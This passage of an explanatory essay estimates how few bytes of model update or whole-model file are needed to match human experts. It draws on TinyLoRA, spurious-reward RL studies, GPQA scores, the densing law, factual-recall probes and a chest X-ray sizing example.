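A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website worked through a small example that helps explain this gap. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Seeing the right answer supplies 1.49 bits on average, while guessing an answer and hearing only whether it was right supplies 0.91 bits. Withholding the right answer therefore loses fairly little information in this case. Most of the gap that Ord describes exists because thousands of tokens share a single grade.

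Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he assumes has about 10^12 parameters and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. He counts the parameters as 3 × 10^13 bits, or 3 bits per token. The close match surprises him, and he guesses that inefficiencies in learning and in storage roughly cancel out.

The match is probably a coincidence, because it depends on counting about 30 bits per parameter. That is close to the storage precision of a 32-bit file and far more than the information a parameter holds. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 would hold 2 × 10^12 bits, or 0.2 bits per training token. This is still 2,000 times the limit for RL with 10,000-token episodes, so the main conclusion holds even though the check fails.

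Ord adds that his figures are limits on what a model could learn, and that rewards for partial success could raise the limit for RL. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an answer passed, but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

### Thirteen parameters

If RL supplies so little information, even 3 million parameters may be more than it needs. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to find out how few would do. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix as follows:

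**W′ = W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) × Vᵀ**

The update is built in four steps:

1. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits W into simple patterns. Each pattern responds to one combination of inputs and pushes the outputs in one direction. The main experiments keep only the two strongest, whose output directions, strengths and input combinations make up U, Σ and V.
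2. A random number generator fills the small grids P₁, P₂ and so on, which stay fixed. With two patterns, each grid is 2 × 2.
3. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on, which control how the patterns are mixed.
4. Several matrices share the same multipliers, which reduces the total further.

Thirteen multipliers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes. The other ingredients don't count towards this total, because the receiver can calculate U, Σ and V from the base model and regenerate the random grids from a seed.

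Morris and colleagues used RL to train 13 parameters of this kind (26 bytes) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters. They report that its GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%, and that training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. But the paper gives two baselines for this model. A table of results from training on harder problems lists the 7B model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, and gives 76% as the score of a 3-billion-parameter model. The 26 bytes therefore added either 15 points or fewer than 4, depending on which baseline is right.

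GSM8K contains grade-school problems, so it is a weak expert criterion in any case. The harder tests left more room for improvement:

| Test | Untrained | 13 parameters (26 bytes) | 196 parameters (392 bytes) | All 7.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 78.2% |
| Minerva Math | 25.7% | 27.1% | 37.1% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 40.4% |
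| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 16.0% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0% | 54.5% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Average | 40.3% | 50.1% | 53.2% | 55.2% |

On average, 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the gain from full training, and 196 parameters produced 87%. Individual scores are noisy because each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points. With a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, 196 parameters produced only 29% of the gain from full training, and even 100,352 parameters produced only 80%.

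Supervised training did worse than RL at these sizes, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues found that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match RL. They argue this is because a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant wording, and the data doesn't mark which parts matter. In RL, whatever affects the reward recurs across many attempts, while the rest tends to cancel out.

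### Guarantees from small updates

An update of 1,000 bytes is too small to hold the answers to half a million problems, so a model that scores well on them with such an update will probably do well on new problems of the same kind. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical guarantee in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

Researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 update for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate the updated model, using 3,984 multipliers, 16 for each of 249 matrices. Finally, they rounded each multiplier to one of five values and compressed the list.

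| Skill | Length of the update | In bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,726 bits | 966 |
| Programming | 3,426 bits | 428 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 3,710 bits | 464 |
| Writing database queries | 7,987 bits | 998 |

These lengths count the base model, which takes up 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, as zero bits.

For an update of C bits, m training problems and n attempts at each, the accuracy on new problems is, with probability 1 − δ, no lower than the accuracy on the training problems minus

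**(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]**

For mathematics, C is 7,726, m is 456,285, n is 64 and δ is 0.05, so the formula subtracts 8.6 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues subtract about 2 more because they measured accuracy on a sample of the problems. If the update took 7 million bits, the formula would subtract about 260 points, so it would guarantee nothing.

The guaranteed accuracies were between 9 and 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, and the small updates kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the large ones. The biggest gain was on database queries, but part of it may come from learning to put the answer between the required tags. The guarantee assumes that the base model did not already depend on the training problems. Many of these problems come from public collections, so Qwen3.5-4B may have seen some during pre-training, which would weaken the guarantee.

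### Does the update contain the skill?

An update of 208 bits can select one of at most 2^208 versions of the base model. That is too little information to encode how to read English, do arithmetic and check a solution, so nearly all the information behind the scores must be in the base model's 15 GB, which the count leaves out. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already hold the necessary knowledge and that the update mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer.

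Experiments with useless rewards support this reading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points. The score rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label, and by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so training must have brought out something the model could already do. One candidate is the model's habit of writing code as part of its reasoning, which is correlated with higher scores. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that useless rewards increased the share of answers with such code from about 65% to over 90%. According to the later version of *Spurious Rewards*, this can happen because the RL method limits how far each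 training step moves the model, and the limit favours behaviour that is already common.

#### Objections to the random-reward results

The gain may be much smaller than it looks. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, notes that critics put the model's score before RL at 64.3% instead of 49.4%, which would mean random rewards added only 6.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat a better prompt. This is a good objection to claims about RL, but it also supports the idea that the model already had the ability, since a prompt that brings it out requires no update.

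The model may also have been remembering answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. To avoid memorized answers, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in which this kind of training appears to trigger memorized answers. If memorization is the whole explanation, the update selects stored answers, which is even further from adding a skill.

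Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models in the original experiments and sometimes made them worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews further conflicting results. Its explanation is that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.

#### The same training on different base models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of memorized test answers by generating their own arithmetic problems. They used copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had saved at different stages of training, and gave each the same amount of RL:

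- After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards made much difference.
- After 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards raised the score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added only 4.3.
- After another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, random rewards raised the score from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

The eight runs behind the last average varied widely. Four ended between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. The effect was also unreliable, since random rewards lowered the average score at some later stages.

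Even so, this is strong evidence that a large improvement can require almost no new information. Someone who had the saved model, the problems, the training program and a numbered list of the eight seeds could rebuild the best run from its seed's number alone, which takes 3 bits to store.

Two further experiments by Mao and colleagues support this. In the first, they trained the 3.9-trillion-token model and the later one on the same texts with the same random rewards. When the earlier model had written the texts, the later one reached 80% in its best run and the earlier one 9.5%, although the average gains were only 4.5 and 0.6 points. In the second, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from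 random tokens, so the instruction must have helped training bring out something the model already had.

#### Evidence that training adds something

Correct rewards worked better than random ones in several of these experiments. The 3.9-trillion-token model improved greatly with correct rewards and hardly at all with random ones, so information about which answers were right made a difference. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen model trained with correct rewards also did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. This is hard to explain if training only makes occasional successes more frequent, though the untrained model might have caught up with more attempts.

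Training may assemble an ability from parts that the base model could not reliably combine. People may disagree about whether that ability is a new skill or an existing one, but the label makes little difference to an estimate in bytes, because the parts come from the base model and the rewards supply few bits.

Results on transfer between subjects are harder to interpret. Ord suspects that RL deepens particular skills without making a model more generally capable. But Zhu and colleagues found that their mathematics update raised the guaranteed score on general-knowledge questions 25.9 points above the base model's score. A 966-byte update trained on mathematics can't have supplied many facts about law or medicine. It may have improved the model's reasoning, or only taught it to give its final answer in the format both tests required.

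### Information or optimization

The smallest update that works may still be larger than the information the task requires, because training can fail to find a good setting of a few parameters even when one exists. Zhu and colleagues trained the same TinyLoRA parameters for mathematics in two ways. After the same number of steps, imitating a larger update gave rewards 10% higher than direct RL did. The parameters could store the same amount of information either way, so limited capacity can't explain why RL did worse.

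This result also casts doubt on the bit-counting explanation for why supervised training needs larger updates. Imitation gives feedback on every token, far more information than a pass or fail, yet it worked better in a very small update. This may be because the model being trained wrote the texts itself, and the copy with the larger update only assessed them. In Morris and colleagues' supervised experiments, the model had to copy solutions from elsewhere. They acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

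In TinyLoRA, keeping more than two patterns per matrix made the results worse, perhaps because the multipliers became harder to train. For a fixed number of bytes, a few 32-bit parameters worked better than twice as many 16-bit ones.

*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project by Gernitis, directly tests the bit-counting argument. Gernitis trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in three ways, giving a reward for the final answer, for each reasoning step, or for every token. If information determined the necessary size of the update, more frequent rewards should have required a higher rank. But rank 1 matched full training in all three cases, and Gernitis concludes that the real limit is the difficulty of training.

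This was a weak test. Each run had only 1,600 episodes, so marks for the final answer supplied at most 200 bytes of information. A rank-1 update for this model has about a million parameters and may never have come close to its capacity, even with a mark for every token. With only 100 test problems, chance could also shift a score by around 5 points. Low-rank updates did fall behind on large supervised datasets, where there was enough to learn for capacity to become a limit.

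### What the size of an update measures

The size of a working update is an upper bound on conditional description length, which is the least information needed to make a particular base model pass a particular test.

| What someone sends | Size | Base model left out of the count (at 16 bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 LoRA update | 6 MB | 16 GB | matches full RL training |
| Zhu and colleagues' mathematics update | 966 bytes | 8 GB | keeps most of the larger update's accuracy |
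| Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters | 26 bytes | 15 GB | two-thirds of the average gain |
| The number of Mao and colleagues' best run | 3 bits | about 14 GB | 77.5%, up from 13.5% |

The same skill can require updates of very different sizes in different base models. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and that larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. A smaller update can therefore result from a better-prepared base model rather than a simpler skill.

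For some purposes, the update is the right thing to measure. A company that offers thousands of specialized versions of one model has to store the base model only once, and someone who already has the base model needs only a short update to get a new version. But the 208 bits are not the whole skill, so putting them into the formula for file size as if they were would give an absurd answer.

Update sizes for mathematics are also a poor guide to skills that depend on facts the base model lacks. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics and warn that their results may not carry over to other fields. Recording which pairs of a thousand drugs interact takes up to 499,500 bits, one for each pair. If a base model had never seen that information and could not derive it, an update that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter would need up to about 250,000 parameters. At 16-bit precision, those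 would take up 0.5 MB, about 19,000 times the size of the 26-byte update.

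## How small a whole model can match experts

A 26-byte update is useless without the 15 GB model it modifies. Measuring a whole model avoids this problem because its file contains everything the model uses on the test. The file also contains much that is irrelevant to the test, so the size of the smallest model that passes is an upper bound on the size of the skill.

### A fixed test

Comparing models over several years requires a test with a published human score. GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", contains 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond contains 198 of the hardest questions. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

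People with PhDs in the relevant field scored 65% on GPQA, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes, according to Steel.dev, which tracks AI benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, the usual figure for scientists with PhDs is 69.7%. baoilleach (2026), a science blogger, argues that this average mixes questions inside and outside each scientist's field. If a third of the questions are in their own field and they get all of those right, they must score about 55% on the rest to average 69.7%. Assuming a perfect score is too generous, since specialists scored only 65% to 74% in their own fields.

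OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model exceeded PhD-level accuracy on GPQA, but it has not published o1's size. The table therefore uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The scores come from the models' developers, and the file sizes are calculated from the parameter counts and storage precision.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Storage precision | File | GPQA Diamond |
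|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | 16 bits | 28 GB | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 8 bits | 671 GB | 71.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 billion | mostly about 4 bits | 14 GB | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | early 2026 | 4 billion | 16 bits | 8 GB | about 76% |

At the end of 2024, no open-weight model had reached 69.7%. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that when o1 appeared, the best downloadable model, Phi-4, scored 20 points lower. About 14 months after DeepSeek-R1 reached 69.7%, a model with less than 1% as many parameters did too. A smaller model than those listed may have reached that score at any of these dates, so the table gives only upper bounds on the size needed.

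DeepSeek-R1 has about 168 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but its file is only 84 times as large. gpt-oss-20b has five times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but its file is less than twice as large because OpenAI stored most of its parameters at about 4 bits each. Qwen3.5-4B would take up about 2 GB at that precision, but someone would have to test whether it still passed.

### How much the test proves

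The result depends on which human score is used as the expert threshold. At 74%, neither DeepSeek-R1 nor gpt-oss-20b passes. A score near 70% on 198 questions also has a standard error of about 3 points, so 71.5% is not clearly above 69.7%.

Test settings can also affect whether a model matches experts. Wizwand's *Expert-level Science Question Answering on GPQA Diamond* lists gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, at 78% in one entry and 69.4% in another. The same table lists Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, at 34% to 36%.

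Some models may have seen the questions during training. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the whole answer key, without the questions, takes 396 bits, or about 50 bytes. Even a very small model has room for that. *The Contamination Paradox* reviews evidence that leaked questions raise scores more in larger models and when the training data contains more copies of the test. Other work it cites found little or no effect in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size. Developers often train small models this way, which may limit the effect of leaks, though nobody has shown this for the models in the table.

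A high exam score also reflects only part of a scientist's job. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) points out that scientists also generate hypotheses, test and refine them, and combine ideas from different fields. GPQA Diamond gives the model a precise question and four possible answers, one of them correct, while a researcher has to find the question first and may spend months on an experiment that fails.

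The top scores on the test are also close to the maximum. OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.5% in November 2026. Small models have therefore passed the human average without matching the largest models.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly the size needed for a given score falls. They define a model's capability density as

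**density = effective size / actual size**

The effective size is the number of parameters that a standard reference model would need to get the same score. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. The researchers estimated the effective size in four steps:

1. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of the same data.
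2. They fitted a formula that predicts a reference model's loss on worked test answers from its number of parameters and training tokens.
3. They used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts the loss into a test score.
4. They took the score of each model under study and worked backwards to the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

They measured the density of 29 open-weight base models using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months according to the paper's rounded growth rate, or every 3.1 months (95 days) according to its more exact rate.

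A revised version later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, describes 51 models released up to April 2025 and a doubling time of 3.5 months. Some later work, including *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), still cites the earlier figures.

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the size needed for a fixed score after t months is

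**N(t) = N(0) × 2^(−t / 3.5)**

The required size falls about 11-fold in a year, so a 6.5-billion-parameter model can match what took 70 billion parameters a year earlier. The drop from gpt-oss-20b to Qwen3.5-4B was close to this rate, with size halving about every three months. The drop from DeepSeek-R1 was faster, but DeepSeek-R1 was the first open-weight model to match experts and was probably much larger than necessary.

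The law describes how developers' methods improved and doesn't show where the improvement must stop. It can't continue indefinitely, because a 4-billion-parameter model would shrink to a single parameter after 32 halvings, or a little over nine years. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to more and better training data. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, while the formula compares both with a reference model trained on one trillion. Part of the apparent rise in density therefore comes from longer training, which earlier models of the same size could also have had.

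Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, raise the same objection and add that the reference models are tiny. The largest has 828 million parameters, so effective sizes in the billions are extrapolations. Xiao and colleagues warn that contaminated tests could distort the results and that other tests would give somewhat different rates.

### Measuring factual recall

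The model size needed to reach a given exam score can fall without models storing facts more efficiently. Bojie Li of Pine AI tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and later revised. The test has 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a university opened. If a model knows only that the year was between 1500 and 2025, it has about 500 years to choose from, and picking the right one takes 9 bits.

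GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but most of those were easy, since a model can only write questions about facts it has stored. Harder questions came from databases. Wikidata supplied 557, many of which ask when a museum, bridge or town was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li wrote or added the remaining 97 to balance the easier levels.

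Six models of increasing size divide the questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. Tier 1 contains the questions that a model with 500 million parameters can answer, and tier 7 contains those that none of the six can. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores.

#### Recall and size

Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 15.9 points. Size explained 91% of the variation. The effect depends on how obscure the facts are:

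| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Small models already answer most of the questions in tier 1, and even the largest models miss most of those in tier 7. A larger model helps most on the tiers in between. To estimate how large a model a profession needs, we therefore have to know how obscure its facts are as well as how many there are.

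Small models can lack facts about even famous subjects. For the most prominent places and institutions in the test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened. Founding years of academic journals were easier than the journals' prominence would suggest, probably because reference lists are full of dates. A well-known drug's rare side effect might be as hard for a small model to recall as the bridge's opening year.

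For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number used per token. This agrees with the capacity experiments on made-up biographies, where parameters not used for a given token still stored facts.

#### The attempt to size closed models

The paper became known for using the same relation in reverse, to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose their size. The first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis and found two problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers but never let a tier's score fall below zero, although the paper said tier scores could be negative. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, such as questions about researchers who share a name. Correcting both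 problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, but they don't trust that estimate either.

Li accepted the criticism and replied that the method can't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. In the revised version, Li drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Li also warns that the method underestimates the size of models trained to be cautious, because it scores a refusal the same as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

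#### Recall over time

Models ten times larger score about 15 points higher, so the densing law predicts that models of a fixed size will gain 1.29 points a month. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Bojie Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% range of −0.04 to 0.33. The first version also found no clear trend, and that result held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including separate adjustments for each developer.

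The data are still consistent with slow progress. At the top of the range, 0.33 points a month, the model size needed for a fixed recall score would nearly halve in a year, while under the densing law it would fall 11-fold.

### Whether reasoning compresses and facts do not

The same method shows how quickly other tests improve among models of the same size:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Points gained per month at fixed size |
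|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning and knowledge | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder academic questions | 0.82 |
| MMLU | academic questions | 0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | obscure facts | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.03 |

The value for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* differs slightly from the 0.13 above because it covers 93 models instead of 100. The SimpleQA value is based on only ten models, but it comes from a separate test and agrees.

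Qwen3.5-4B scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond with 1/168 as many parameters. But the fitted line predicts a score of about 34% on the obscure facts for a model of its size, and 69% for one the size of DeepSeek-R1. So an estimate based on the small model's exam score could badly understate the file size needed for a job that depends on recalling such facts.

The evidence supports weaker versions of the two conclusions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, that skills such as reasoning compress and that factual knowledge doesn't. For facts, the evidence shows that developers did not noticeably improve storage per parameter in those three years. They may not have tried, since few customers pay for obscure facts such as the founding years of small towns. In the biography experiments, repeating facts more often doubled the amount stored per parameter, and removing irrelevant text raised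 it up to 20-fold. Ordinary models may therefore be able to store more facts per parameter, up to the limit set by the information in the facts themselves.

Part of the gain on reasoning may come from extra computation. DeepSeek-R1 and the later models in the first table write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, while Phi-4 does not. Like a chess program with more time to search, these models can work out things they would otherwise have to store. Extra thinking helps recall much less. Across 30 pairs of models with and without it, scores on the obscure facts rose by an average of 2.3 points. So a higher exam score at the same size can come from more computation per question, better use of the parameters, or both.

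### Karpathy's cognitive core

If reasoning takes few parameters and facts take many, a designer could try to keep the reasoning and drop the facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, proposed this in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wants to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of algorithms and strategies for solving problems. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, a forum post about the interview, quotes him describing "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

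A core with 3 billion parameters would take up 6 GB at 16 bits per parameter. In the interview, Karpathy guessed that even a billion parameters might eventually be enough for a good conversation partner that would look up facts it lacked. A model that size would take up 1 GB at 8 bits per parameter.

The progress of small models makes it plausible that one could match experts. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, while a Gemma model he counts as 58 times smaller scores about 65%. He also points out that answering a question about someone's email shouldn't require calculations with parameters that store the order of the kings of England.

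Goedecke nevertheless doubts that the most useful models will have almost no general knowledge. People learn to reason from concrete examples, and a model that loses the examples may also lose the technique. Good abstractions may also need many parameters. He cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a larger model also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such concepts, a small core might not hold enough of them.

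That finding compares existing trained models of different sizes, so it doesn't establish how many parameters the concept of "pet" requires. Small models trained by better methods might form the same abstractions. GPQA scores have risen rapidly at a fixed model size, which suggests that earlier small models were far from their limits.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, objects on different grounds. He argues that someone equally intelligent who knew far less would in effect be rather dumb, and gives young people as an example. This is a serious problem for looking things up, because people need some knowledge to know what to look up. GPQA provides some evidence of this, since skilled non-experts scored only 34% even though they could search the web for more than half an hour. A model can read much faster than a person, so it might get more out of the same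 search.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue more generally, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, that a system that can do many things should be harder to compress than one that only plays Go or only recognizes objects, because the world is full of details that don't follow from any rule. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. They report that networks that sort everyday photographs into categories could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, or 400 KB at 32 bits per parameter.

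They also suggest that people recognize about 30,000 categories of objects and might know megabytes about each. At 1 MB per category, that comes to 30 GB, or 240 times Landauer's estimate for everything a person remembers. Megabytes per category is probably far too high, but the argument holds even if people know only a few facts about each. A core that must handle everyday situations without looking everything up would have to store many of those facts.

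### Networks for a single kind of puzzle

Some networks are hundreds of times smaller than Karpathy's core. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal described a recursive model with 7 million parameters, which take up 14 MB at 16 bits each. It has only two layers and runs them repeatedly. At each step, it updates its working notes and uses them to revise its answer.

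The model solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than many large language models at the time. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A version with about 5 million parameters solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them.

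These scores show that repeated computation can replace many parameters when the input contains everything the solver needs, but not that 14 MB is enough for general reasoning. The network can't read a sentence, so it couldn't attempt any GPQA question. Its training for ARC-AGI also included the example pairs from the test puzzles, so it learned something about each puzzle before answering it. It then answered many recoloured and rotated copies of each puzzle and chose the most common result.

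The count of 7 million parameters also leaves out a table of learned labels that identify the puzzle being solved. If each of 800 puzzles had 1,000 copies, and each copy had a label of 512 numbers, the table would hold about 410 million numbers, nearly 60 times as many as the network. Solving one puzzle requires only that puzzle's labels, but the model has to learn them by training on that puzzle's examples.

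A conventional search program smaller than a kilobyte can solve any Sudoku, because the rules are short and a computer can test possibilities quickly. Solving Sudoku therefore doesn't require 5 million parameters.

### Distillation

Developers make many small models by distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In ordinary training, a model learns only from the word that actually came next in a text. In the fullest form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60% and "physician" 35%, the student learns from one example that both words fit and how well each one does. In a simpler form, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote.

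Distillation gives the student model more information per example, which helps it reach its storage limit, but doesn't increase the number of bits its parameters can hold. A commenter on *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* argues that a distilled model and a small model trained for long enough on ordinary text should end up with about the same room for facts.

Pruning or distilling a larger model also doesn't guarantee an efficient small one. Xiao and colleagues compared several models made in these ways with the larger models they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its original. They suggest that the others had not been trained for long enough. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, below the expert line that a 4-billion-parameter model passed about a year later.

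The teacher's bytes don't belong in the student's total, because the student runs without the teacher. But the teacher still counts toward how hard the student was to create. Developers may have been able to make a 4-billion-parameter model only because they had a much larger one to train it with.

### Retrieval and the honest total

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then be smaller, because the documents store facts that its parameters would otherwise hold, but the documents can make the whole system larger.

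The estimated 20 billion words in English Wikipedia and English textbooks take up 120 GB as plain text, or 15 GB with good compression. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right about how much knowledge these texts contain, a 7 GB model could hold it. The texts take up more space because they also preserve the exact wording.

The search index can be even larger. Many systems represent each passage as a list of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are similar to the question's. With 100 words per passage, 20 billion words need 200 million lists. If each list has 768 numbers at 16 bits each, the index takes about 307 GB. A keyword index would be much smaller but might miss passages that use different words from the question.

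However, well-organized reference data can take up almost no space. A table showing which pairs among a thousand drugs interact takes at most 62 KB, so adding it to an 8 GB model hardly changes the total size. The table also gives exact answers and is easy to update, so there is little reason to store such facts in the model's parameters.

| Item | Include in the size of the running system? |
|---|---|
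| Every parameter in the file, at its actual storage precision | Yes, including those that a given token doesn't use |
| The base model beneath an update | Yes |
| Another model that the system calls for help | Yes |
| Documents, tables and their search index | Yes, listed separately if the human expert may use the same works |
| The code that runs the network | Yes, though it matters only for very small models |
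| The teacher and the training data | No, because only the developers need them |
| The test questions | No, because the system receives them during the test |

A system that searches the live web has no meaningful total size, because no one can say in advance which pages it will need. Someone estimating the size can report the model alone and list web access as a permitted aid, but should then compare the system with an expert who can also search the web.

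## A complete estimate, and what forecasters may infer from it

Reading chest X-rays is a good worked example because researchers have tested several AI systems of known size against radiologists. The sizes of those systems provide a check on the estimate.

### The estimate

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, gave nine radiologists a test that can serve as the expert criterion. For each chest X-ray, taken from the front, the radiologists said which of 14 findings were present, such as pneumonia, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. They did not see the patient's history or earlier X-rays. They took an average of 240 minutes for 420 images, or 34 seconds per image. For this estimate, a system passes if it is at least as accurate as the radiologists on every finding, takes no more than a minute per image, and uses no reference works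 or web searches.

Suppose a radiologist needs 10,000 hours to learn the skill, which is about five years of full-time work, or 3.6 × 10^7 seconds. Suppose also that each parameter holds 2 bits, as in the experiments with made-up biographies, and takes up 8 bits in the file. The table uses the three retention rates from the memory research, ranging from Landauer's 2 bits per second to a deliberately extreme 100.

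| Bits retained per second | Information | Parameters | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 × 10^7 bits | 36 million | 36 MB |
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^8 bits | 180 million | 180 MB |
| 100 | 3.6 × 10^9 bits | 1.8 billion | 1.8 GB |

The 10,000-hour figure overstates the training needed for this test, because radiologists spend some of that time learning to read other kinds of scan. But parameters may store visual judgment less densely than memorized facts. If they stored only 0.2 bits each, every file in the table would be ten times larger.

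### What it takes for granted

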